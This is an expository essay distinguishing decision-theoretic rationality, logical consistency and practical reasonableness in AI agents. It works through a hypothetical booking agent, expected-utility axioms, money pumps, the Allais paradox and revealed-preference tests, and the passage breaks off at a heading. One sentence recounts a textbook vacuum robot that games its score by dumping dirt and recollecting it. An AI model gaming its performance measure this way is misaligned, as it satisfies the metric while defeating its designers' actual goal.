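# Senses of rationality in AI agents: decision-theoretic, logical and practical

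## Three standards of rationality and one example

Rationality is thinking and acting as reason requires. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists study it but do not agree on what it is. In *Foundations of Rationality*, Chater (2025) describes it as central to cognitive science but poorly defined, and notes that some people use the word as a synonym for intelligence or reasonableness. Formal work on rationality has long been divided among logic, which deals with what follows with certainty from given premises; probability theory, which deals with uncertain judgements; and rational choice theory, which deals with decisions.

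Someone who calls an AI agent rational may have any of three standards in mind, and an agent can meet one and fail another. An agent has *decision-theoretic rationality* if there is one set of probabilities and one scoring of outcomes under which all its choices have the highest expected utility (the average score, weighted by probability). It has *logical consistency* if everything it believes or asserts could be true together. It has *practical reasonableness* if it responds sensibly to the reasons in a situation, which include other people's interests, shared norms and the purpose of the task.

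### A charity's booking agent

A 1995 artificial intelligence textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares that definition with six later ones and adopts a narrower one, under which an agent is a system that can pursue goals through fairly complex action, in several domains, with little outside control. Such systems differ in how much they do unsupervised, how much they can affect, how complicated their goals are and how many kinds of task they can handle. Many current agents consist of a language model plus software that gives it a memory and tools. The tools determine what the agent can do, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out, while its autonomy depends on how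 someone has configured it. For example, a model with a flight-search tool can recommend a ticket, but it also needs a payment card to buy one.

Suppose a small charity has such an agent book its travel. A staff member has to attend a meeting in another city, and the agent can search for flights, keep notes and pay. The agent could go wrong in at least three ways.

- The *swapping agent* prefers itinerary A to itinerary B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with a booking for B and pays a fee to change to A. Then it pays to change from A to C, and from C to B. After three fees it holds the booking it began with.
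- The *muddled agent* records that the meeting is on Tuesday. It also records that a Wednesday arrival is on time.
- The *six-dollar agent* has preferences and beliefs that fit together perfectly well. It books a journey with four connections and a 3 a.m. arrival, because this saves six dollars.

Most people would call all three irrational, but each has a different fault, and a test for one fault could easily miss the others.

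### Beliefs, preferences, probabilities and ends

A *belief* is a state that represents how things are. A *preference* ranks one option or outcome above another. A *probability* here is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 that a connecting flight will leave on time. An *end* is something the agent is trying to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while aims are supposed to make the world fit them. If the booking agent learns that the meeting is not on Tuesday, it should stop believing that it is. If it learns that the traveller has no ticket yet, it has no reason to give up the aim of getting one.

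Whether software has beliefs in the way people do is a hard question, but the three standards can be applied without answering it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require agents to have humanlike mental states. They give the example of a robot that crosses a room and carries out complex tasks there without having anything like a person's beliefs about the room. For the booking agent, any note or statement that guides its bookings can count as a belief, and any steady tendency to choose one thing over another can count as a preference.

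Chater observes that when we ascribe a belief or desire to something, we already expect it to act rationally in light of that belief or desire. If the agent wrote "Tuesday" in its notes and then booked as though the meeting were on Thursday, an observer could say that it believed the meeting was on Tuesday and acted irrationally, or that the note was never a belief. We can therefore call an agent irrational only if much of its other behaviour is orderly enough to show what it believes and wants.

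### What exactly is under judgement

Someone checking the agent's work might look at a single answer, a pattern of choices, the reasoning process, or the goals the agent pursues.

Single answers are the easiest to check but often the least informative. If the meeting is on Tuesday, "A Wednesday arrival is on time" is false, but it need not be irrational, since the agent may have copied a misprint from the invitation. No single answer reveals the swapping agent's fault, because each swap gives it an itinerary it prefers to the one it held, and paying for any one swap might have been sensible. The fault is in how its preferences combine, and finding it takes at least three comparisons. Even then, the checker has to rule out a change of mind, because an agent that learned about a strike between swaps may never have held all three preferences at once.

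*(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), separates rational reasoning from rational behaviour and notes that researchers mostly assess behaviour because it is easier to observe. Paul Samuelson made the same move in economics in 1938, when he proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. But a system can reach a good result through bad reasoning, or do badly because the test was flawed. The survey borrows a distinction from developmental psychology between competence, meaning what a system knows and can do, and performance, meaning what it shows on a given occasion. A machine may perform poorly on a task that suits people but not machines, and we can learn little about its competence from that result.

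Philosophers disagree about whether reason can also assess ends, such as whether saving six dollars is worth pursuing if someone loses sleep as a result. On the view that goes back to David Hume, it cannot, because reason finds the means and desires supply the ends. Rationality then demands only *instrumental rationality*, effectiveness in choosing means to whatever ends one has. Many philosophers have found this the least controversial norm of practical reason. Others reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no one has reason to take a means to a worthless end, so the instrumental norm cannot stand alone.

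### Structural and substantive requirements

The swapping agent and the muddled agent each have attitudes that clash with one another, unlike the six-dollar agent. Philosophers call a requirement that attitudes fit together *structural*, and a requirement that attitudes respond to good reasons *substantive*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) lists inconsistent beliefs and cyclical preferences as plausible structural failures, and describes several features that distinguish such failures.

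These faults usually lie in a combination of beliefs or preferences. Neither of the muddled agent's notes is at fault alone. (Strictly, the notes contradict each other only given a further belief, that an arrival is on time only if it comes before the meeting.) Two employees who disagree about the date, and so about which note is wrong, can still agree that the notes conflict. A stranger who has never seen the charity's calendar can spot the conflict too. The fault would be the same if the notes were about vaccines or chess, just as a cycle of preferences is a cycle whatever A, B and C stand for.

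The case against the six-dollar agent is different because it depends on when the meeting starts, how tired the traveller will be, and how much six dollars matters to this charity. Someone who knew only that the agent ranks itineraries by price and chose the cheapest one would find nothing wrong. But knowing that a failure lies in a combination does not settle which kind of failure it is. In the encyclopedia's example, a person intends to go to a job interview tomorrow and also intends to wear swim shorts tomorrow. Each plan may be fine separately, but the problem with having both is still substantive.

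Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that these are two kinds of rationality and that neither is a form of the other. They imagine Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also that he himself cannot fly. Tom's brother Tim believes that he himself is Superman and that Superman can fly, so he believes that he can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in that he holds more beliefs against the evidence, but more rational in that his beliefs fit together and Tom's do not. Both verdicts seem right, and it is hard to get both from a single scale. The six-dollar agent is in Tim's position, because it is coherent but wrong.

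Fogal and Worsnip argue that a rational agent must respond to roughly what its evidence supports, rather than to all the facts, though they think even this is hard to make precise. In their example, a customer asks for a gin and tonic and the barman serves a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. The customer who drinks it makes a dreadful mistake but not an irrational one. If the glass stands in a garage and smells of petrol, a customer who believes it is gin does not have this excuse. Similarly, if the airline's site listed the 3 a.m. arrival as 3 p.m., the agent's booking would turn out badly but would not be unreasonable for that reason.

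On one widely held reading, structural requirements also leave open how to resolve a conflict. The muddled agent could remove the contradiction by correcting the date of the meeting or by dropping the claim that Wednesday is on time. It has to check the invitation for evidence of which change to make.

Not everyone accepts the division. John Broome reserves the word "rationality" for the structural kind, and argues in *Reasons and rationality* against defining rationality as a correct response to reasons. Others try to reduce structural failures to substantive ones. They suggest that beliefs clash when the reasons could never support all of them together. The usual reply is that each attitude may be permissible even when the combination is not. Suppose the evidence permits a probability of either 0.60 or 0.61 that a flight is late, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 that it is on time. An agent that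 picks 0.61 for late and 0.40 for on time has picked two permissible probabilities that add up to 1.01. This reply seems good, although it assumes that evidence can permit more than one probability. Part of the dispute is about which kind should be called "rationality". Whichever use is adopted, a tester can find the muddled agent's error from its notes alone, but not the six-dollar agent's.

### Belief and action

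An older division separates *theoretical* rationality, which governs what to believe, from *practical* rationality, which governs what to intend and do. Practical rationality can be confused with practical reasonableness, which is only one standard within it. The swapping agent fails in practical rationality because it chooses badly, but the standard it violates is structural.

| Standard | Agent that fails it | Kind of requirement | Mainly about |
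|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic rationality | Swapping agent | Structural | Action |
| Logical consistency | Muddled agent | Structural | Belief |
| Practical reasonableness | Six-dollar agent | Substantive | Action |

The three standards fit the distinction between belief and choice only approximately. Decision-theoretic rationality concerns choices, but it relies on probabilities, which are a kind of belief. Contradictory beliefs also affect actions, since the agent that holds them will eventually act on one, for example by booking somebody on a Wednesday flight. Instrumental rationality inherently involves both belief and choice, because it connects what an agent intends to what it believes about the means.

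The table also has a gap, because none of the three standards is mainly concerned with whether beliefs have support. Suppose the agent decides, on no evidence, that the nearest airport has closed, and sends everyone by bus. Its beliefs may be consistent, and its bookings may be the best possible if the airport is closed. The fault is substantive and theoretical, since the agent holds a belief without support. It counts as a failure of practical reasonableness if the belief leads to a silly journey, but otherwise it may not.

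Whether the six-dollar agent was instrumentally rational also depends on its end. The booking was a good means to the lowest fare, but a poor one if the end was to get a colleague to the meeting in a fit state to take part. We can't tell from the booking which end the agent had. The charity may have written "always take the cheapest fare" in the instructions and meant something less literal, in which case the question is how a sensible assistant would have read it.

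### "Rational agent" in AI research

AI researchers have not settled on one of these standards. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field, and they trace the variety to its borrowings from economics, philosophy and psychology. In economics, rationality means consistent preferences and maximised utility. In philosophy it tends to mean justified belief and action, and in psychology the meaning is openly contested. Even within AI the target moves. They list four goals, which they take from Russell:

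- *Perfect rationality*: the agent maximises expected utility with every action.
- *Calculative rationality*: the agent would eventually compute the best choice, though perhaps after the plane has left.
- *Bounded rationality*: the agent takes the first option that is good enough, an idea that comes from Herbert Simon.
- *Bounded optimality*: the agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

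*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) repeats Russell's list but replaces Simon's entry with meta-level rationality, the capacity to choose well how much to compute as well as what to do. It also objects to the whole approach, arguing that if being rational means maximising utility, and people ought to maximise utility, then nobody could act rationally and unethically. This argument is weak because a utility function in decision theory can represent any preferences, including a strong preference for saving six dollars. The paper makes a better objection when it says that consistent preferences are only a small part of what people ordinarily mean by "rationality".

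Work on language models has added more definitions. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for a rational agent: its decisions rest on facts, it does not contradict itself, irrelevant context does not sway it, and it can rank its options. The list mixes substantive and structural demands. The paper presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so the six-dollar agent could satisfy all four without refuting the proposal.

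*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts its tests into theoretical and practical ones, and its choices show that the line between the two is hard to draw. It puts overconfidence under theoretical rationality but the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone, under practical rationality, although both are errors about belief. The tests also include games in which players choose between cooperating and defecting. When the game is played once, a model scores as more rational the more it defects. In the tests of collective rationality, which include an endlessly repeated version, groups score by how efficient their joint outcome is. Game theory can justify the difference, because repetition changes which strategies benefit a player, but a single total for "rationality"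 would still combine rather different qualities.

*Against Coercion* (2026) defines rationality more loosely, as the capacity to think and plan ahead, which many animals have. Responsiveness to reasons is a more specific capacity, which an agent has when it plans explicitly in terms of reasons and can change course in response to facts and norms.

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, by contrast use a narrower, measurable definition. They take a value function as given and define irrationality as the shortfall between the utility a model achieves and the utility that ideal reasoning would achieve. In one test, a judge model compared answers with ones that people had preferred, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.492. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model used as the stand-in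 for ideal reasoning, averaged 0.713, so the shortfall was 0.221. On mathematics problems they set the ideal at 1, so the shortfall is the error rate. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem therefore counts as irrational, which neither logical consistency nor ordinary speech would require. The definition does clearly separate irrationality from having the wrong values. If the six-dollar agent's value function is price, it has no shortfall, and anything wrong with it lies in its values.

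## Decision-theoretic rationality: preferences, probabilities and expected utility

The swapping agent fails the decision-theoretic standard because no set of scores fits its preferences. Itinerary A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a set of scores when the options involve chance.

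### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's options are *lotteries*, which lead to outcomes with known probabilities. A ticket that gets the traveller to the meeting with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves them at the airport, is a lottery. So is a certain outcome, with a probability of 1. In the notation below, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If Y ≽ X also holds, the agent is indifferent (X ~ Y). If it does not, the agent strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y). A mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms:

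- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The swapping agent violates this.
- *Continuity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some probability p. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in between.
- *Independence*: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing both options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

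Philosophers have disputed every one of these axioms. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty, which would violate completeness. Economists who equate preference with choice can take completeness for granted, since people always choose something in the end. Most philosophers, though, think of a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, and many of them doubt that rationality requires a judgement about every pair of options. A common compromise is that an agent may have gaps in its preferences as long as it could fill them without violating the other axioms.

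Some argue against transitivity by pointing to comparisons in which a different feature stands out each time. A buyer choosing among three cars might compare one pair by speed, another by safety, and the third by looks. John Broome replies that a fully described car cannot become more or less desirable merely because it is compared with a different car.

People will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a very small risk of death. This choice is consistent with continuity, even though the axiom looks wrong to people who think they would never risk their lives for $10. Continuity is hard to test. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) points out that continuity conditions place no restrictions on preferences over a finite collection of options, so a tester with a finite list of questions cannot detect a violation.

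### The theorem and a worked choice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number, such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. If a lottery X leads to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … = Σ pᵢu(oᵢ).

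A result of this kind, which matches a list of axioms to a formula, is a *representation theorem*.

Suppose the booking agent cares about three outcomes: the traveller arrives the evening before the meeting, arrives an hour before it, or misses it. We assign the evening arrival a utility of 1 and the missed meeting a utility of 0. To find the utility of the same-day arrival, we offer the agent a choice between that arrival for certain and a gamble between the other two outcomes, and adjust the gamble's probabilities until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 0.75 chance of the evening arrival, the same-day arrival has a utility of 0.75.

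The agent must now choose between two tickets at the same price. The evening flight arrives the night before the meeting with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 the airline cancels it and the traveller misses the meeting. The morning flight arrives an hour before the meeting with probability 0.95, and otherwise arrives too late.

- Evening flight: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
- Morning flight: 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.7125

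An agent that satisfies the axioms will book the morning flight. It would make the same choice if the utility scale had endpoints other than 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the late arrival would have a utility of 4, and the flights would have expected utilities of 3.80 and 3.85. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, only changes the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

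A ranking of the three outcomes would not have been enough to determine the choice. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same ranking, but they give the morning flight an expected utility of 0.475 and reverse the choice. The agent's preferences between gambles are also needed, because they show how far apart the outcomes are in utility.

### How Savage gets probabilities from preferences

In that example, the airline's cancellation rate was given. Agents usually have to estimate probabilities themselves, and the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that preferences can reveal these estimates too. He replaced lotteries with *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, the act "leave the umbrella at home" assigns a pleasant walk to dry weather and a wet one to rain.

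If an agent can win the same prize by betting that a flight will leave on time or by betting that it will leave late, and it prefers to bet on "on time", it treats that as the more likely event. Savage took this preference as the definition of finding one event more probable than another. Comparing the flight with tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair puts a number on the probability. For example, the agent might prefer a bet on the flight leaving on time to a bet on at least one head in two tosses (probability 0.75), but prefer a bet on at least one head in three tosses (probability 0.875) to the bet on the flight. Its probability for an on-time departure is then between 0.75 and 0.875, and longer series of tosses can narrow the range as far as anyone likes.

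This works only if the preferences are orderly enough. Savage's six axioms begin with completeness and transitivity. The *sure-thing principle* plays the part of independence: where two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent ignores those states when it compares them. The value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent bets on. The agent must also prefer something to something else, and it must be possible to divide the states finely enough, as the coin tosses do. Given all this, there is exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u, such that the agent ranks every act f by

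U(f) = Σ P(sᵢ)u(f(sᵢ)),

where f(sᵢ) is the outcome of f in state sᵢ.

A drawback of Savage's theory is that the agent must have preferences over every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. One such act produces a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. Nobody could perform it, and it is unclear why a rational agent should have a preference about it.

### What utility does and does not tell us

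The figure of 0.75 came from the booking agent's preferences between gambles. It summarises those preferences, so the morning flight's higher expected utility cannot be the reason the agent prefers it. The agent need not have calculated anything either, because any agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility. An agent that violates the axioms has no utility function to maximise.

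A utility function also doesn't justify the preferences it describes. If every preference the booking agent has were reversed, so that it liked missed meetings best, the new preferences would satisfy the axioms just as well, and the new utilities would be the old ones multiplied by −1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some theorists reject this thin reading and hold that utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, which the agent might know by introspection. If they are right, utility could help explain choices. But the representation theorems do not establish that utility measures anything real. They show only that suitable numbers exist, and they would show the same for an agent with no inner life.

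### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences, which the axioms rule out, is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it could have kept. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a newly appointed academic: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

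The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing, because someone who foresaw the later offers could avoid the loss. If only the last exchange costs money, the academic can see that accepting B will lead to paying $20 to get A back. The academic prefers C to having A and $20 less, and so takes C and stops there, having paid nothing.

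Gustafsson's repair is to ask for the money first. The dean now makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. If the academic refuses, exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If the academic refuses again, exchange A for C at no charge.

An academic with foresight reasons backwards from the third offer. They would accept it, because they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since they prefer B to C, they would accept the second offer too. So the first offer is in effect a choice between A minus $20 and B. If the academic's preference for A over B is worth more than $20, their foresight leads them to pay $20 for a contract they already had.

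The argument has premises that one could reject. One is that an agent with a strict preference would pay at least something to satisfy it. Another is that only the options still ahead should matter at each step. Some philosophers reject the second and hold that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, so it does not matter that few deans behave like this. The conclusion is therefore narrower than it may appear, and Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm.

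Gustafsson also offers money pumps for completeness and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The corresponding argument about probabilities, the Dutch book, uses bets instead of trades.

### The Allais paradox

Independence has caused more trouble than transitivity, because many thoughtful people violate it and see nothing wrong with doing so. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. Someone draws one ticket from a hundred, and the prizes are as follows:

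| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| S | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people choose P, the certain million, over Q. Most choose S over R, since a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million.

No utility function fits both choices. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $5 million a utility of 1, and write u for the utility of $1 million. Then:

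- P over Q requires u > 0.89u + 0.10, so 0.11u > 0.10.
- S over R requires 0.10 > 0.11u, so 0.11u < 0.10.

The same quantity would have to be both greater and less than 0.10, which is impossible for any value of u. Saying that the first million matters more than the other four only raises u, so it does not remove the contradiction.

The table shows why there is a conflict with independence. P and Q have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do R and S. On the other tickets, P is identical to R, and Q to S. An agent that ignored what its options had in common would therefore choose either P and R or Q and S.

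One reply is that the common choices are mistakes. Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson were among those who found independence compelling in itself. The prize on tickets 12 to 100 is the same whichever option one picks, so on this view it can't be a reason to pick one over the other. The case gets stronger if the draw has two stages. Suppose the organiser first announces that the ticket is between 1 and 11. In both games, the player now chooses between a certain million and ten chances in eleven of five million. Unless prizes that are no longer possible affect this choice, the player will choose the same way in both games, and so will abandon their original preference in one of them.

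Another reply is that the table misdescribes the outcomes. Someone who takes Q and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and will probably feel terrible, whereas someone who takes S and draws ticket 1 would most likely have got nothing anyway. If the regret lowers the utility of that one outcome by d, then preferring P to Q requires only that 0.11u > 0.10 − 0.01d. With u at 0.9, both choices maximise expected utility as long as d is more than 0.1. This is psychologically believable, at least for some people, but redescribing outcomes in this way could excuse a violation of almost any axiom.

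### Buchak's alternative to independence

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that independence is too strong. Suppose two people would both rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but does not want to risk having none. Under expected utility theory, both must get less utility from the second cup than from the first, but only one of them does.

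Using the utility function to explain all caution also has strange results when the stakes rise. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would, at every level of wealth, turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

Buchak therefore adds a *risk function* r, which says how much weight an agent gives to a chance p of doing better. To value an option, take the utility of its worst outcome, then add each improvement on it, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives a 10% chance a weight of only 0.01. If $1 million has a utility of 0.8, the four options come out as follows:

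- P: 0.8
- Q: 0.99² × 0.8 + 0.1² × 0.2 = about 0.786
- R: 0.11² × 0.8 = 0.00968
- S: 0.1² × 1 = 0.01

Under the theory, P ranks above Q and S ranks above R, without any reference to regret. The theory still has axioms and a representation theorem, but a weaker condition replaces the sure-thing principle.

The two-stage draw remains a problem for Buchak, since a cautious agent may no longer want to follow its plan once it learns something new. Such an agent may even pay to avoid free information. Buchak defends these payments by distinguishing what is rational for gathering evidence from what is rational for getting what one wants. The payments are uncomfortable to defend, but redescription may leave the theory unable to rule anything out.

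### When do two outcomes count as the same?

The swapping agent could also redescribe its preferences. Perhaps it wants "B after having tried A and C" rather than just itinerary B, and considers $60 a fair price. Its preferences then contain no cycle. This works for any agent, because we can assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of what it actually does and 0 to every other history. As the research group AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that does nothing but twitch.

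This is the *individuation problem*. Until someone settles which differences between outcomes the agent may care about, "it maximises expected utility" rules out nothing.

The axioms need some detailed descriptions of outcomes, so we cannot solve the problem by banning them. Savage requires an outcome to have the same value in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so it fails this requirement unless the description includes the weather, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires the agent to rank an impossible act that produces "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Adding more detail to the outcomes creates more of these impossible acts. Including regret in the Allais outcomes causes the same problem, because the agent would have to rank lotteries in which it regrets passing up a certain million that it was never offered.

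Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. Paying $20 for A and "paying $20 for A when I could have kept it" would then be a single outcome, and the money pump would work again. The rule seems sensible, but to apply it a tester must first make some judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about. Decision-theoretic rationality was supposed to be a structural standard, which a tester could apply without knowing what is worth wanting.

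Writers on AI have looked for a restriction that requires less judgement. The online essay *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* considers several. It gives the example of someone who wants a red apple in odd-numbered hours and a green one in even-numbered hours, and who pays to swap each time. This looks irrational only if we assume that the person cares about money and does not care what time it is. One reader replied that commuters pay for a train to work in the morning and another home in the evening, and this does not make the railway a money pump. The essay favours counting an agent as more of a utility maximiser if its preferences stay the same over time and under tiny disturbances. It concedes that stability over time is not enough by itself, because a weak chess program and a strong one could both pass if each prefers whatever move it would make in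 a given position.

Some philosophers accept that the theory forbids nothing and use it to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. This use is respectable, but it means the theory no longer sets a standard that an agent could fail.

Experimenters face the problem in a milder form, because they write the options themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used the four axioms to test language models, and its questionnaires determined what counted as the same option. Andrews argues that representation theorems suit such tests well, because a model that satisfies all the relevant axioms on a set of questions cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. Andrews also suggests giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is not obvious that answers given in different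 roles should agree. Any verdict then holds for those options in that role. Andrews acknowledges that a model that passes could still have terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function.

### Coherence, success and scores

People who call an agent rational in this sense may mean that its preferences are coherent, that it is good at achieving its goals, or that it does well on a particular test. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

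An agent can have coherent preferences and still be bad at choosing means to its ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, though, that expected utility theory seems to prescribe both consistent preferences and taking the means to one's ends, and that the representation theorems appear to merge the two. Suppose an agent thinks its flight will probably leave on time and wants a prize, but stakes the prize on the flight being late. By Savage's definition, the agent must believe that the flight will be late. Its preferences may be coherent, so the expected utility formula will represent it as a consistent agent that expects a delay, when in fact it is bad at choosing means.

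An agent that always takes what it believes to be the best means can still fail if its beliefs are wrong. If the booking agent puts the chance of making a ten-minute connection at 0.99, it can maximise expected utility on every trip and still strand half the staff. The swapping agent might serve the charity well for years if no airline offers it the right three exchanges in the right order.

A test score is different again, because somebody else chooses what to measure. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that does whatever it expects to maximise its *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and already knows. The designer sets the measure. Later editions give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, so they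 advise designers to reward a clean floor instead.

If the charity judges its booking agent by the average fare, the six-dollar agent will score very well. An agent that prefers travellers to arrive rested will score badly, although its preferences are coherent and it is very good at satisfying them. A high score does not require preferences, since a fixed list of the cheapest airline for each city could achieve one.

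Coherent preferences also don't determine how an agent should calculate expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility uses the probability of each outcome *given* the act. If utility is measured in dollars, taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theorists object that the choice cannot change what is already in the box. If the probability that the million is there is q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so they say the agent should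 take both. Two agents could therefore agree about the predictor and the value of money, have coherent preferences, and still choose differently. Anyone who scored them on their winnings would favour the agent that takes one box, but a causal decision theorist would answer that the predictor had settled who would get the million before either of them chose.

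## Do AI models have coherent preferences?

The axioms of expected utility only restrict how an agent's choices fit together. They don't determine, for example, how to divide ten dollars between coffee and sandwiches, which has no correct answer. Andrews sees this as an advantage for testing AI models, because a tester can make up choice problems and look for conflicts among a model's answers without needing human labels or knowing what the model ought to want. Testing people this way is slow, because an axiom applies to an enormous number of combinations of choices, but a model can answer thousands of questions quickly.

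### Two purchases that conflict

Suppose the charity gives its booking agent $10 a day for refreshments. On Monday coffees cost $1 and sandwiches $2, and the agent spends the full $10 on two coffees and four sandwiches. On Tuesday coffees cost $2 and sandwiches $1, and the agent spends the full $10 on four coffees and two sandwiches.

Either purchase alone is consistent with coherent preferences, but together they suggest contradictory ones. On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket for $8 and had $2 left. It bought Monday's basket instead, which suggests that it prefers Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost $8, so the same reasoning suggests that the agent prefers Tuesday's.

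Economists say that an agent *directly reveals* a preference for basket x over basket y when it buys x although it could have afforded y. Purchases can also reveal a preference through a chain. If they reveal x over y and y over z, they also reveal x over z. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) requires that if an agent's purchases reveal x over y, directly or through a chain, then x cost at least the agent's whole budget when it bought y. Suppose an agent could have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday but bought a different one. If Monday's basket cost $8 on Tuesday, when the agent had $10, the two purchases violate the axiom.

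Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that always rises with more goods explains every purchase on the list. A tester can apply this representation theorem in practice because it needs only the preferences the agent has shown. Many different utility functions may fit the same list.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how bad a failure is by ignoring narrow comparisons. For a given fraction e, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only if the rejected basket would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases do not conflict. Here the agent spent $10 each time and the rejected basket would have cost $8, so the purchases conflict for any e above 0.8, and the index is 0.8. An agent whose purchases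 satisfy GARP has an index of 1.

However, an agent that violates GARP can also have an index of 1. For example, if coffees and sandwiches both cost $1 on Monday and the budget is $6, the agent still buys two coffees and four sandwiches, but Tuesday's basket would also have cost exactly $6. The purchases still conflict, but any e below 1 removes Monday's comparison and therefore the conflict. Andrews proves that if the tester draws prices at random and the agent spends its whole budget, such ties have a probability of zero. Another solution is to measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the original example, if the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket on the day it cost $8 and sell it to the agent on the other day for $10, making $4 in total. This measure catches every violation, but it can jump when the agent's purchases change slightly, which may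 make it awkward to use in training.

### Axiom tests on language models

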